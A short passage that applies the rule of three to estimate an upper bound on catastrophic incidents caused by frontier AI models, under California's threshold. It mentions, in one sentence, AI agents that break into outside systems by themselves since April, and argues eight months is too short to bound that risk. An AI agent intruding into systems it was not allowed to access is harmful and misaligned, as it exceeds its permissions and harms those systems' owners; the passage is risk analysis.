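In the four years since ChatGPT's release, no frontier model is known to have caused a single incident that meets California's catastrophic threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. If the hazard is constant, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.75 such incidents a year. But agents that can break into outside systems by themselves are much newer. If we count that danger from April, when the first clearly dated breaches began, we have only about eight months without a catastrophe, which is too short to rule out four such incidents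 a year.
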